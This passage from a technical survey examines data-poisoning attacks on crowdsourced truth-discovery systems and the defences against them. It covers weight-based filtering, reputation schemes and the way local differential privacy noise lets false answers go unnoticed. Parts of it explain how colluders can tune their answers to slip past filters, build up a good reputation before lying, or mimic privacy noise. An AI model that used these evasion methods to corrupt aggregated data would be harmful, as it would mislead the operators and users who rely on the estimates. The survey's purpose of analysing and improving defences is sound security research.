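By this calculation, at 30 percent each malicious worker looks less influential than an average honest one, although together they do the most damage. CRH's unequal weights would change the numbers, and malicious workers with high weights would be easier to spot. Dividing by n_u also helps, since it keeps workers from scoring low merely because they gave few answers.

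MIE left smaller errors than MWA in the experiments, but it needs much more information. The server has to know that an attack is under way, what the attacker wants and how many workers are malicious, though not which items they target. Fang and colleagues point out that the two defences are therefore not directly comparable. If the server overestimates the number of malicious workers, it removes honest ones, and if it underestimates the number, some malicious workers remain. When there is no attack, every worker it removes is honest.

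### Source filtering

Huang and colleagues also remove workers, but they use a fixed threshold T and don't need to know how many are malicious. They estimate each worker's bias b (the average error) and the variance σ² of the errors around it. The server drops any worker whose b² + σ² is above T, then runs CRH on the rest.

The true values are unknown, so the server works from differences between workers' answers. If one website's temperatures average two degrees above another's, its bias must be two degrees higher. To turn these differences into individual biases, Huang and colleagues require the biases to sum to zero. Each worker's estimated bias is then that worker's average answer minus the average over all workers, including the malicious ones.

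For the variances, they use the fact that two independent workers without bias have a mean squared difference of σ_k² + σ_j². They find the individual variances that best fit all these sums. The printed derivation contains three errors:

- The covariance term has the wrong sign, although this has no effect because the next step sets the covariance to zero.
- The formula omits (b_k − b_j)², which it should subtract from the mean squared difference. A biased worker therefore also appears to have a high variance, so the filter counts the bias twice.
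- A constraint on the sum of the variances lacks a factor of 2.

With the printed constraint, the solution for each worker is the mean squared difference between their answers and those of everyone in the crowd, including a difference of zero from their own. This adds the crowd's average variance to every worker's estimate. The workers stay in the same order, but the threshold corresponds to a lower variance. If the average variance were 2, a threshold of 5 would remove unbiased workers with variances above 3.

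Huang and colleagues tested eight thresholds from 1 to 50 on the 30-city temperature data, with four malicious workers and sixteen honest websites. Thresholds from 3 to 20 reduced the error. Very low thresholds removed so many honest websites that the error was higher than without the defence. A threshold of 50 had no effect because it removed no source that influenced the result.

With a threshold of 5, the error under attack was lower than the error of undefended CRH without an attack, because the filter also dropped some inaccurate websites. But Huang and colleagues needed the true temperatures to see which thresholds worked. Someone running a server without the true values would have to guess the threshold, and the right one depends on the units.

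The method also works best when every worker answers every item. If items were assigned at random, two honest workers would share about 45 items in the Emotion data but only about two in the Synthetic data, which is too few to estimate a variance.

### Colluders who submit identical values

Huang and colleagues assume that honest workers' errors are independent, but they apply the resulting formula to every pair of workers, including malicious pairs. If two colluders submit identical values, the difference between those values is zero. The formula treats this as evidence that both workers have low variance, but it shows only that they made the same errors.

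Suppose the sixteen honest websites are unbiased and equally accurate, with an error variance of 1. Four colluders report identical values two standard deviations from the truth, half of them too high and half too low, so their average error is zero. Each colluder's mean squared difference from all twenty websites is 4.0, compared with 2.5 for an honest website. If the colluders' errors were the same size but independent, the figure would be 5.2. The filter can still catch these colluders if the threshold is between 2.5 and 4.0, but their agreement makes this harder.

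For n honest workers and m colluders, the colluders' score is no higher than an honest worker's as long as their mean squared error is at most

(n + m − 2)/(n − m)

times the honest variance. With sixteen honest workers and four colluders, this is 1.5. The colluders can therefore be about 1.2 standard deviations away from the truth on every item and still look as reliable as everyone else.

The malicious sources would then hold about a fifth of the weight and shift the estimates by roughly 0.24 standard deviations, compared with the earlier estimate of 0.3 for four malicious sources that always report the end of the range. So an attacker who reports values just moderate enough to pass the filter would keep about four fifths of the shift and two thirds of the squared shift.

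### Attackers who know the defence

Neither group tested an attacker who adapts in this way. Fang and colleagues computed their false values for undefended CRH or GTM, then gave them to a server using MWA or MIE. Huang and colleagues likewise computed theirs for CRH without the filter. The results show the defences help against an attacker who doesn't know about them. But both groups otherwise assume the attacker knows the server's method, which would include any defence.

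An attacker who knows about MWA has no reason to report extreme values. In the example with twelve headline ratings, two malicious answers of 61 have the same effect as two of 85, since either pair fills the top group and pushes higher honest ratings into the middle. Malicious workers also lose less weight by giving the less extreme answers, and they can use the weight they keep by placing some answers inside the middle groups.

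An attacker can counter MIE by spreading the false answers over more workers so that each has little influence. MIE always removes a number of workers equal to the expected number of malicious ones, so it would remove an honest worker for each malicious worker it misses.

Fang and colleagues' formulation applies to any truth discovery method, so they could have put MWA in the lower level. The gradient would need care because the estimate has kinks where an answer moves from one group to the next. An attacker could also skip the gradient and try many combinations of answers on a copy of the server's program.

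Tahmasebian and colleagues show how much this kind of adaptation can matter for yes-or-no labels. They optimised a separate attack against each of eight aggregation methods, including majority voting, the Dawid-Skene model and a neural network. Every method's accuracy fell to zero at a much smaller fraction of malicious workers than when those workers simply gave wrong answers. The methods also performed about equally badly against the optimised attacks, although some had done much better than others against the simple one.

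The results also depended on what the attacker wanted. Dawid-Skene was among the best methods when malicious workers lied on every question. In another test, they lied on only a fifth or a tenth of the questions and answered the rest correctly. Dawid-Skene's overall accuracy stayed high, but it was one of the worst methods on the targeted questions because the correct answers had made the malicious workers look reliable. Those answers also generally raised the methods' overall accuracy, so an operator who monitored only overall accuracy could mistake the attack for an improvement.

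The neural network was the most robust method overall, and collecting more answers per question generally helped. These rankings may not apply to numeric labels. Tahmasebian and colleagues leave open whether anyone can guarantee a specific level of robustness for a crowd system.

### Limits that hold for any false answers

Guarantees of this kind exist for some related problems. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) study systems in which each person scores only a few of many alternatives, such as online videos. They require that removing any one voter changes each final score by less than a chosen amount L. F malicious voters then can't move a score by more than F × L, whatever they submit.

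Neither the mean nor the median meets this requirement. If no honest person has scored a video, one malicious voter can set its median to anything. Allouah and colleagues therefore modify the median. It is the value z that minimises the total distance Σ |z − y_u|, where y_u is voter u's score, and they add a penalty for moving away from zero:

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − y_u|

Each voter pulls the result z up or down with the same force, however extreme their score, while the penalty pulls z back toward zero with a force of z/L. Adding one voter can therefore move z by at most L.

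Suppose the server measures the headline's scores from the middle of the scale, 50, and sets L to 1. The ten honest ratings then give an estimate of 46, and a malicious rating of 85 raises it to 47. If nobody else had rated the headline, a malicious worker could raise the estimate only from 50 to 51. But the same limit applies to the honest ratings. Their ordinary median is 37.5, which is 12.5 points below 50, and ten workers who can each move the estimate by one point can't bring it that far.

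Another of their methods limits each voter's influence to L but still returns the plain average once there are enough voters. It is guaranteed to return the average when an item has at least 8Δ/L answers, where Δ is the furthest a score can be from the middle of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, an L of 1 would require 400 answers per item. With ten answers, as in the Emotion data, the guarantee would need an L of 40, which allows far more damage than the attacks achieved.

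Allouah and colleagues combine these methods in a voting system called Mehestan, which also adjusts for differences in how people use the scale. In a simulation with 150 voters and 300 alternatives, setting L to 0.1 made the results slightly less accurate without an attack but more robust to malicious voters. The malicious voters all submitted the same random scores rather than optimising their attack, but the limit on their influence would also hold against an optimised attack. Mehestan recovers scores only up to a change of scale, which is enough for ranking videos but not for estimating a temperature.

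A server couldn't just add CRH weights to these methods and keep the guarantee, because each worker would then also affect the estimates through everyone else's weights.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves a guarantee for finding the best items in a large collection, such as the top tenth, that holds even if most workers are malicious. It assumes that the server assigns items at random and that the person running the server rates a few items independently.

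The method assumes that reliable workers roughly agree about which items are good. If they make up a fraction r of the crowd, they form one large group with similar preferences, and there can be at most 1/r separate groups of that size. The server looks for such groups by filling in missing ratings from patterns in the existing ones, then compares the groups with the manager's own ratings. Without the manager's ratings, a malicious majority could imitate the honest workers' pattern on a different set of items, and the data would not show which group was honest.

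If β is the share of items the server wants to select and ε is the acceptable loss in their average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, the number of ratings needed is proportional to

1/(β r³ ε⁴) per worker, and about 1/(β ε²) from the manager, apart from a logarithmic factor.

When there are as many items as workers, the numbers of ratings required from each worker and from the manager do not grow with the size of the crowd. But the number per worker can be very large. To find the top tenth of items with a loss of at most 0.1 when 90 percent of workers are reliable, each worker must rate about 137,000 items, multiplied by an unknown constant. The Emotion data have only 700 items. Steinhardt and colleagues think the requirement for workers is probably higher than necessary, while the one for the manager is close to the minimum.

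Their guarantee covers the selection of good items, not numeric estimates, although they note that the manager could recover approximate ratings by checking a few items at each quality level. The guarantee assumes that reliable workers make independent errors, but it allows malicious workers to collude and to know how the reliable ones behave.

### Reputation from earlier rounds

A system that uses the same workers repeatedly can also judge them by their past answers. *RDPP-TD* multiplies each worker's CRH weight by a reputation score, the share of past tasks on which the worker's answer was close enough to the estimate. It can also refuse workers whose reputation is below a threshold.

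Tests of the scheme used weather data from cities around Beijing and Guangzhou and simulated workers, 30 percent of whom gave random answers. The scheme's root-mean-square error was a third lower than CRH's, but the plain median did about as well as the scheme. Reputation made a bigger difference when colluding malicious workers formed a majority. When 80 percent of workers were malicious, the scheme was still fairly accurate, while the errors of CRH, the median and the mean rose above 15.

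The defence depended on malicious workers having low reputations. When the researchers raised their reputations from 0.2 to 0.5, the quality score, which is 1 for a perfect estimate, fell from 0.820 to 0.413. With 40 percent malicious workers, the score fell only from 0.976 to 0.913. Refusing workers with low reputations restored most of the accuracy, but the tests didn't include attackers who optimised their answers or built up a good reputation first.

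Such an attacker could answer honestly for many rounds and then lie on a few important items. A worker with 95 good answers and five bad ones would still have a reputation of 0.95. Reputation also depends on agreement with the system's own estimates, not with the truth. If colluders control the estimates in the early rounds, they gain reputation while the honest workers who disagree with them lose it.

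Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Enhance the Quality of Mobile Crowdsensing Data Without Ground Truth?*, add a second source of evidence. Their system, PRBTD, trains a neural network on past sensor data to predict what workers should report. The predictions can be wrong when the past data are noisy or the measured values change suddenly, so PRBTD uses them to learn how workers' reports should relate to one another, rather than comparing the reports with them directly. It then combines these relationships with reputation to find bad data.

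PRBTD identified malicious workers more accurately than existing methods in its designers' experiments, but it needs past data that come mostly from honest workers. An attacker who had supplied false values for long enough could influence what the network learned to predict, and a server attacked from the start would have no clean past data to train on.

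## How privacy noise helps the attacker

The defences so far compare each worker's numbers with everyone else's. In some crowd systems, honest workers add noise to their numbers before sending them, because exact answers could reveal where they have been or how healthy they are. This noise also makes false answers harder to spot.

### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person's data from what a system releases. In the original form, a trusted server collects the true answers and adds random noise to the results. In the local form, workers add the noise themselves, so the server never sees a true answer. As *Differential Aggregation against General Colluding Attackers* (2023) defines it, the local form requires that for any two true answers x and x′ and any report y,

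Pr(report y | true answer x) ≤ e^ε × Pr(report y | true answer x′)

A smaller privacy budget, ε, means more noise and stronger privacy. With a budget of 0.1, any report is at most 1.11 times as likely under one true answer as under another, so it reveals almost nothing. With a budget of 3, it can be 20 times as likely.

For continuous answers, workers usually add Laplace or Gaussian noise. The Laplace noise has a scale of R/ε, where R is the largest possible difference between two answers and ε is the privacy budget. If answers range from 0 to 100 and ε is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 141 points. Gaussian noise allows a small probability δ of exceeding the privacy limit.

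*Towards Differentially Private Truth Discovery for Crowd Sensing Systems* (2018) proposes a scheme in which each worker draws a random noise variance and adds Gaussian noise with that variance to their data. The server then gives more weight to workers who added little noise, so accuracy drops only slightly. But malicious workers have no reason to add noise, and leaving it out makes them look the most reliable.

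### Hiding among scattered answers

The made-up headline from earlier had ten honest ratings between 10 and 85, and one malicious worker could raise their plain average by at most 4.1 points without leaving that range. Suppose the honest workers add Laplace noise with a privacy budget of 1. About 60 percent of their reports then fall outside the 0 to 100 scale, so the server can't reject a report for being out of range. The highest of the ten reports is typically more than 220 points above the honest mean, and a malicious report at that level raises the average by about 20 points.

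The noise also makes the weights favour the attacker. A malicious worker who skips the noise and answers 60 points too high on every item has a squared error of 3,600 per item, while the noise alone gives an honest worker 20,000. By a rough calculation with ten honest workers, CRH would give the malicious worker more than one and a half times the weight of an honest one.

If 10 percent of the crowd answers 60 points too high, the average shifts by 6 points. With only ten ratings, the noise that honest workers add for privacy does more harm than this attack, since it gives the average a standard error of 45 points. Recruiting more people reduces this error but not the shift, provided the malicious fraction stays the same. With 1,000 honest workers, the standard error falls to 4.5 points, which is less than the shift.

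### Dividing by p − q

Randomised response is a local method for answers from a short list. Workers report the true answer with probability p and each of the other answers with probability q. For k possible answers, Zheng and colleagues give

p = e^ε/(k − 1 + e^ε) and q = 1/(k − 1 + e^ε)

On a scale from 1 to 5 with a budget of 1, p is 0.405 and q is 0.149. Someone whose true answer is 5 then reports 3.5 on average, because the random answers pull every average towards the middle. To remove this bias, the server computes

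estimate = (average report − q × k(k + 1)/2) / (p − q)

Here p − q is 0.256, so dividing by it multiplies every difference between reports by 3.9. A malicious worker who simply sends a 5 has the same effect as an honest worker with a true answer of 10.8. If ten honest workers have true answers that average 3, this report raises the expected estimate by 0.71, compared with 0.18 without randomised response.

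| Budget | Multiplier with 2 possible answers | Multiplier with 5 possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 49 |

The attacker gains this advantage only by skipping the randomisation. A malicious worker who pretends that 5 is their true answer and then randomises it like everyone else raises the estimate by 0.18 on average, the same as without privacy. *V𝜖rity* therefore proposes verifiable forms of local privacy. Proof that a worker randomised correctly would remove the multiplier, but wouldn't by itself prevent the worker from lying about the true answer.

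Zheng and colleagues' weighted version of the correction mistakenly subtracts the constant once instead of multiplying it by the workers' total weight. For ten workers with a CRH weight of 2.3 each and an average report of 3, the printed formula gives an estimate of 11.4 on the five-point scale. This is presumably a misprint, because the experiments could hardly have worked with that formula.

### Imitating the noise

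*Disguised as Privacy* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023; online 2022) presents the disguise-based data poisoning attack (DDPA), the first attack on truth discovery designed to hide false answers in privacy noise. The attacker estimates the distribution of the honest workers' noisy answers and draws false answers from a similar distribution, shifted in the direction of the attack. If the noise is twice as wide, the attacker can shift the false answers twice as far without making them look more unusual.

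As in the earlier attacks, the result is a bi-level problem, which the researchers solved by alternating between the false answers and the server's weights. In tests on the Emotion scores and on synthetic data, the attack went undetected, and stronger privacy made it more dangerous.

DDPA imitates Laplace or Gaussian noise, so it works only for continuous answers. Workers add such noise to their data before sharing it, as in local differential privacy, although DDPA's designers speak of differential privacy in general.

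### Integer labels

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues extended the idea to integer labels under randomised response. Their attacker knows the privacy method, knows that the server uses CRH, and sees data from some of the honest workers, 30 percent by default. It tries to push as many estimates as possible above their pre-attack values. Like Miao and colleagues, they replace the count of raised estimates with a smooth S-shaped curve, here the hyperbolic tangent. They keep the problem small by having all malicious workers submit the same answers.

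The attack solves the upper level with the weights held fixed, using the augmented Lagrangian method, a gradient method that penalises false answers outside the allowed limits and adjusts the penalty as it runs. With fixed weights, raising a false answer always raises the estimate, and a higher estimate always improves the objective. The exact solution is therefore the highest allowed label on every item, which the attacker can find without any optimisation. The objective improves more slowly as an estimate rises, so a program that stops early could leave some answers below the limit.

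They tested the attack on the smile images that Miao and colleagues also used, where 1 means a genuine "Duchenne" smile and 2 means any other. Damage was 86.4 percent higher with a privacy budget of 1.0 than with a budget of 3.0, and the malicious workers received high weights.

The attack doesn't account for all of that increase. The damage measure is the share of items whose final label differs from the true one, so it includes mistakes the server would have made without an attacker. Suppose eight honest workers, about the average per image, all know the right label. Randomised response turns their majority against it for about 9 percent of images at a privacy budget of 1.0, counting half of the ties, but almost never at a budget of 3.0. Comparing different attacks at the same budget gives better evidence that noise helps the attacker. The optimised attack did more damage than all four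 alternatives, including Miao and colleagues' *Attack under Disguise*, and its lead grew as the budget shrank.

Neither of the two datasets contains real ratings. One codes the sentiment of tweets about the weather as 1 for neutral, 2 for positive, 3 for unrelated to the weather, 4 for "can't tell" and 5 for negative. A neutral and a negative answer therefore average to 3, "unrelated to the weather". Applying CRH's weighted average to such codes makes little sense, so the results are weaker evidence about numeric labels than the formulas suggest.

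The same study proposes a defence that searches for the workers whose removal would undo most of the damage. It uses differential evolution, which keeps a set of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines and tests them. Like MIE, it requires the server to know how many workers are malicious and what the attacker wants. Zheng and colleagues measure detection by the chance that a random malicious worker looks more suspicious than a random honest one (0.5 is guessing). On the smile data, this chance fell from 0.90 with a budget of 2.8 to 0.73 with a budget of 1.0. The defence still left fewer wrong labels than MWA, which takes a median of weighted group averages.

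### Testing whether an answer is noise

In a paper from March 2025, Zheng and colleagues return to continuous answers and add a server that looks specifically for attackers hiding in the noise. For each worker, it computes

Λ(u) = Σ log(F*(y_ui)/F(y_ui))

where the sum runs over all items. F is the distribution the server expects from honest workers on that item, and F* is the one it expects from malicious workers. A positive Λ means that the answers fit the malicious pattern better. This is a likelihood-ratio test, the most powerful way to choose between two fully known distributions.

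For example, suppose honest reports on an item have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and the server expects malicious reports to have a mean of 50 and the same spread. A report of 48 then adds (8² − 2²)/(2 × 10²), or 0.30, to the worker's score. Fifteen such reports add up to 4.5, which makes the malicious explanation about 90 times as likely as the honest one. If privacy noise doubles the standard deviation to 20, the same reports add up to only 1.1, and the ratio falls to about 3.

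The server rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then drops every worker whose score is above a threshold τ. Because the highest score is always 1, any threshold below 1 makes the server remove at least one worker, even when nobody is attacking.

### A game in which the defender moves first

The attacker in the 2025 paper knows the test, including F*. It looks for the distribution of false answers that shifts the estimates most while meeting two limits:

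- The false answers must stay close to the honest distribution, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily samples reveal a difference between two distributions.
- The expected value of Λ must stay below a ceiling ζ.

Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, moving the whole honest distribution by d gives a divergence of d²/(2σ²). The first limit alone would therefore let the attacker shift the false answers by an amount proportional to σ. Under the second limit, the attacker must avoid values that the server considers typical of malicious workers. The attack worked best at intermediate values of ζ, because a very low ζ allows little damage and a very high one lets the server catch the malicious workers.

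Choosing F* reverses the roles in Fang and colleagues' problem, because the server now moves first and anticipates the attacker's response. Zheng and colleagues alternate between finding a good defence and finding the attacker's best response to it until neither side can improve its result with small changes, though a better defence may exist elsewhere.

The formulas leave some practical problems open. To search over distributions, the server represents F* as a polynomial with adjustable coefficients. A polynomial can't be a probability distribution over all real numbers, and where it is negative, the logarithm in the test is undefined. The server also tries to minimise the shift from the pre-attack estimates, but to compute those estimates it would need to know which workers are honest.

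### Results on SynData and Emotion

The researchers used the Emotion scores and SynData, a synthetic set in which 500 workers each answer all 400 items. When the server had no extra defence, the new attack did about as much damage as DDPA. Both did more damage than two simple attacks, Fang and colleagues' optimised attack, and SubPac, which plans its answers against a substitute method. With Gaussian noise, a budget of 1.0 and a δ of 0.1, the new attack's gain was 73.5 percent higher on SynData and 80.8 percent higher on Emotion than that of one of the weaker attacks, but the researchers don't say which one.

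On SynData with Laplace noise, cutting the privacy budget from 1.0 to 0.1 raised the attacker's gain by 99.9 percent, to 108.52. The cut made the noise ten times as wide, so an attacker limited only by a fixed divergence could have multiplied the squared shift by 100. The extra noise helped the attacker, but much less than that calculation would allow.

The next table shows how much the game-based defence reduced each attack's gain at a budget of 0.1.

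| Data | Attack | Reduction with Laplace noise | Reduction with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynData | DDPA | 80.8 | 69.7 |
| SynData | New attack | 54.2 | 44.1 |
| Emotion | DDPA | 211.6 | 254.7 |
| Emotion | New attack | 181.9 | 94.6 |

The defence worked better against DDPA, which doesn't account for it. On SynData with Laplace noise, the defence removed half of the new attack's gain of 108.52.

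### Older defences under noise

Zheng and colleagues also tested MWA against the new attack, along with Huang and colleagues' source filtering, which removes workers with a high estimated bias or variance. With Laplace noise and a budget of 0.1, MWA reduced the gain by 26.3, source filtering by 50.5 and the game-based defence by 181.9.

The paper is inconsistent about which dataset these numbers describe. The passage comparing the three defences gives the exact figure, 181.9455, for SynData, but the introduction and a later passage give it for Emotion. If the undefended gain on SynData was 108.52, the figure can't belong to SynData, because a reduction that large would make a sum of squares negative. The comparison therefore probably describes Emotion. If so, the new attack's stated lead over DDPA under the defence implies that the undefended gain was at least 228. MWA then removed at most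 12 percent of that gain, source filtering at most 22 percent and the game-based defence at most 80 percent.

Noise weakens defences based on the median because it moves percentiles farther from the middle. At a malicious fraction of 10 percent, the attacker can push the median only to the 56th percentile of the honest ratings, with or without noise. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the shift is about 3 points without noise and about 12 when Laplace noise with a scale of 100 dominates them. The median is still a sensible choice under Laplace noise when nobody attacks, since its mean squared error in large crowds is half that of the average.

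### How large the gains are

The gain in the 2025 paper is the sum of the squared shifts over all items, while Fang and colleagues report a mean over the targeted items. A gain of 181.9 over the 700 Emotion items is a root-mean-square shift of about half a point. If the printed numbers were means instead, the root-mean-square shift would be 13.5 points.

Even the larger figure is small compared with the privacy noise. If a worker's ratings span 100 points, a privacy budget of 0.1 gives each report a noise standard deviation of 1,414 points, and averaging ten such reports still leaves a standard deviation of about 447. The gain excludes this error because it compares expected estimates, in which the noise cancels. The attack is therefore most successful at a budget where the noise would make the server's Emotion estimates useless even without an attack.

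The attack problem, as printed, also sets the expected estimate after the attack equal to the mean of the false answers, as though malicious workers held all the weight. If they held a tenth of the weight, the estimate would shift only a tenth as far, and the squared shift would be a hundredth as large. If the reported gains rely on this formula, they are too high.

### Private estimates without worker weights

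Research on local privacy has studied the same weakness in systems that count all reports equally. *PoisonCatcher* (Shuai, Tan and colleagues, 2024) summarises *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) as showing that even a little poisoned data can bias many kinds of statistics, and that the bias is worse when the privacy budget is small or the list of possible answers is long. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols* (2025) covers questions such as how many people earn between two amounts. Its attacks gave a malicious user 5 to 10 times the influence of a normal one, and adapted versions evaded the detection method proposed in the same paper.

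Stronger privacy doesn't help every attacker. Li and colleagues studied an attacker who steers the mean and variance of an income survey to chosen values, and found that a smaller privacy budget made the survey more secure. One likely reason is that steering requires an accurate forecast of the honest total. With ten honest workers and Laplace noise of scale 100, an attacker who can't see the noisy reports would miss a target for the average by about 41 points. *Fine-Grained Manipulation Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, published in 2026, extends steering to data streams, where the attacker forces successive estimates, including means, to follow a chosen course.

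Other recent work looks for privacy methods that limit what a false report can do. *On the Robustness of LDP Protocols for Numerical Attributes* compares methods that sort numbers into bins with methods that reconstruct the whole distribution, and proposes measures for comparing attacks across methods. In *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (2026), one existing method resisted poisoning fairly well because it allows few possible reports, but its error was relatively large even without an attack. A new method had a small error without an attack, which grew slowly as contamination increased. Another existing method resisted poisoning on three real datasets but was much more vulnerable on a fourth, which had 100 dimensions.

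Servers can also look for patterns over time. Shuai and colleagues' system for industrial sensors checks whether results stay similar from one period to the next and whether related measurements still move together. It scored above 90.7 percent on a measure that penalises missed poisoning more than false alarms. Shuai and colleagues also describe an attack that alters the noise instead of the answers, for example by biasing a temperature sensor's random errors in one direction. The sensor then measures the temperature correctly but sends biased reports.

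Zheng and colleagues plan to study attacks on shuffle privacy next, in which an intermediary mixes the reports so that the server can't tell who sent which. Each worker can then add less noise. *Robust Single-message Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocol for Accurate Distribution Estimation* (2026) already describes attacks in which compromised users of such systems place false values around a target. It also describes a reconstruction method that reduces the attacks' effect. Less noise would make it harder for malicious workers to hide. But if shuffling separated each worker's answers, the server wouldn't know which came from the same person, so it could no longer compute CRH weights or remove a suspicious worker.
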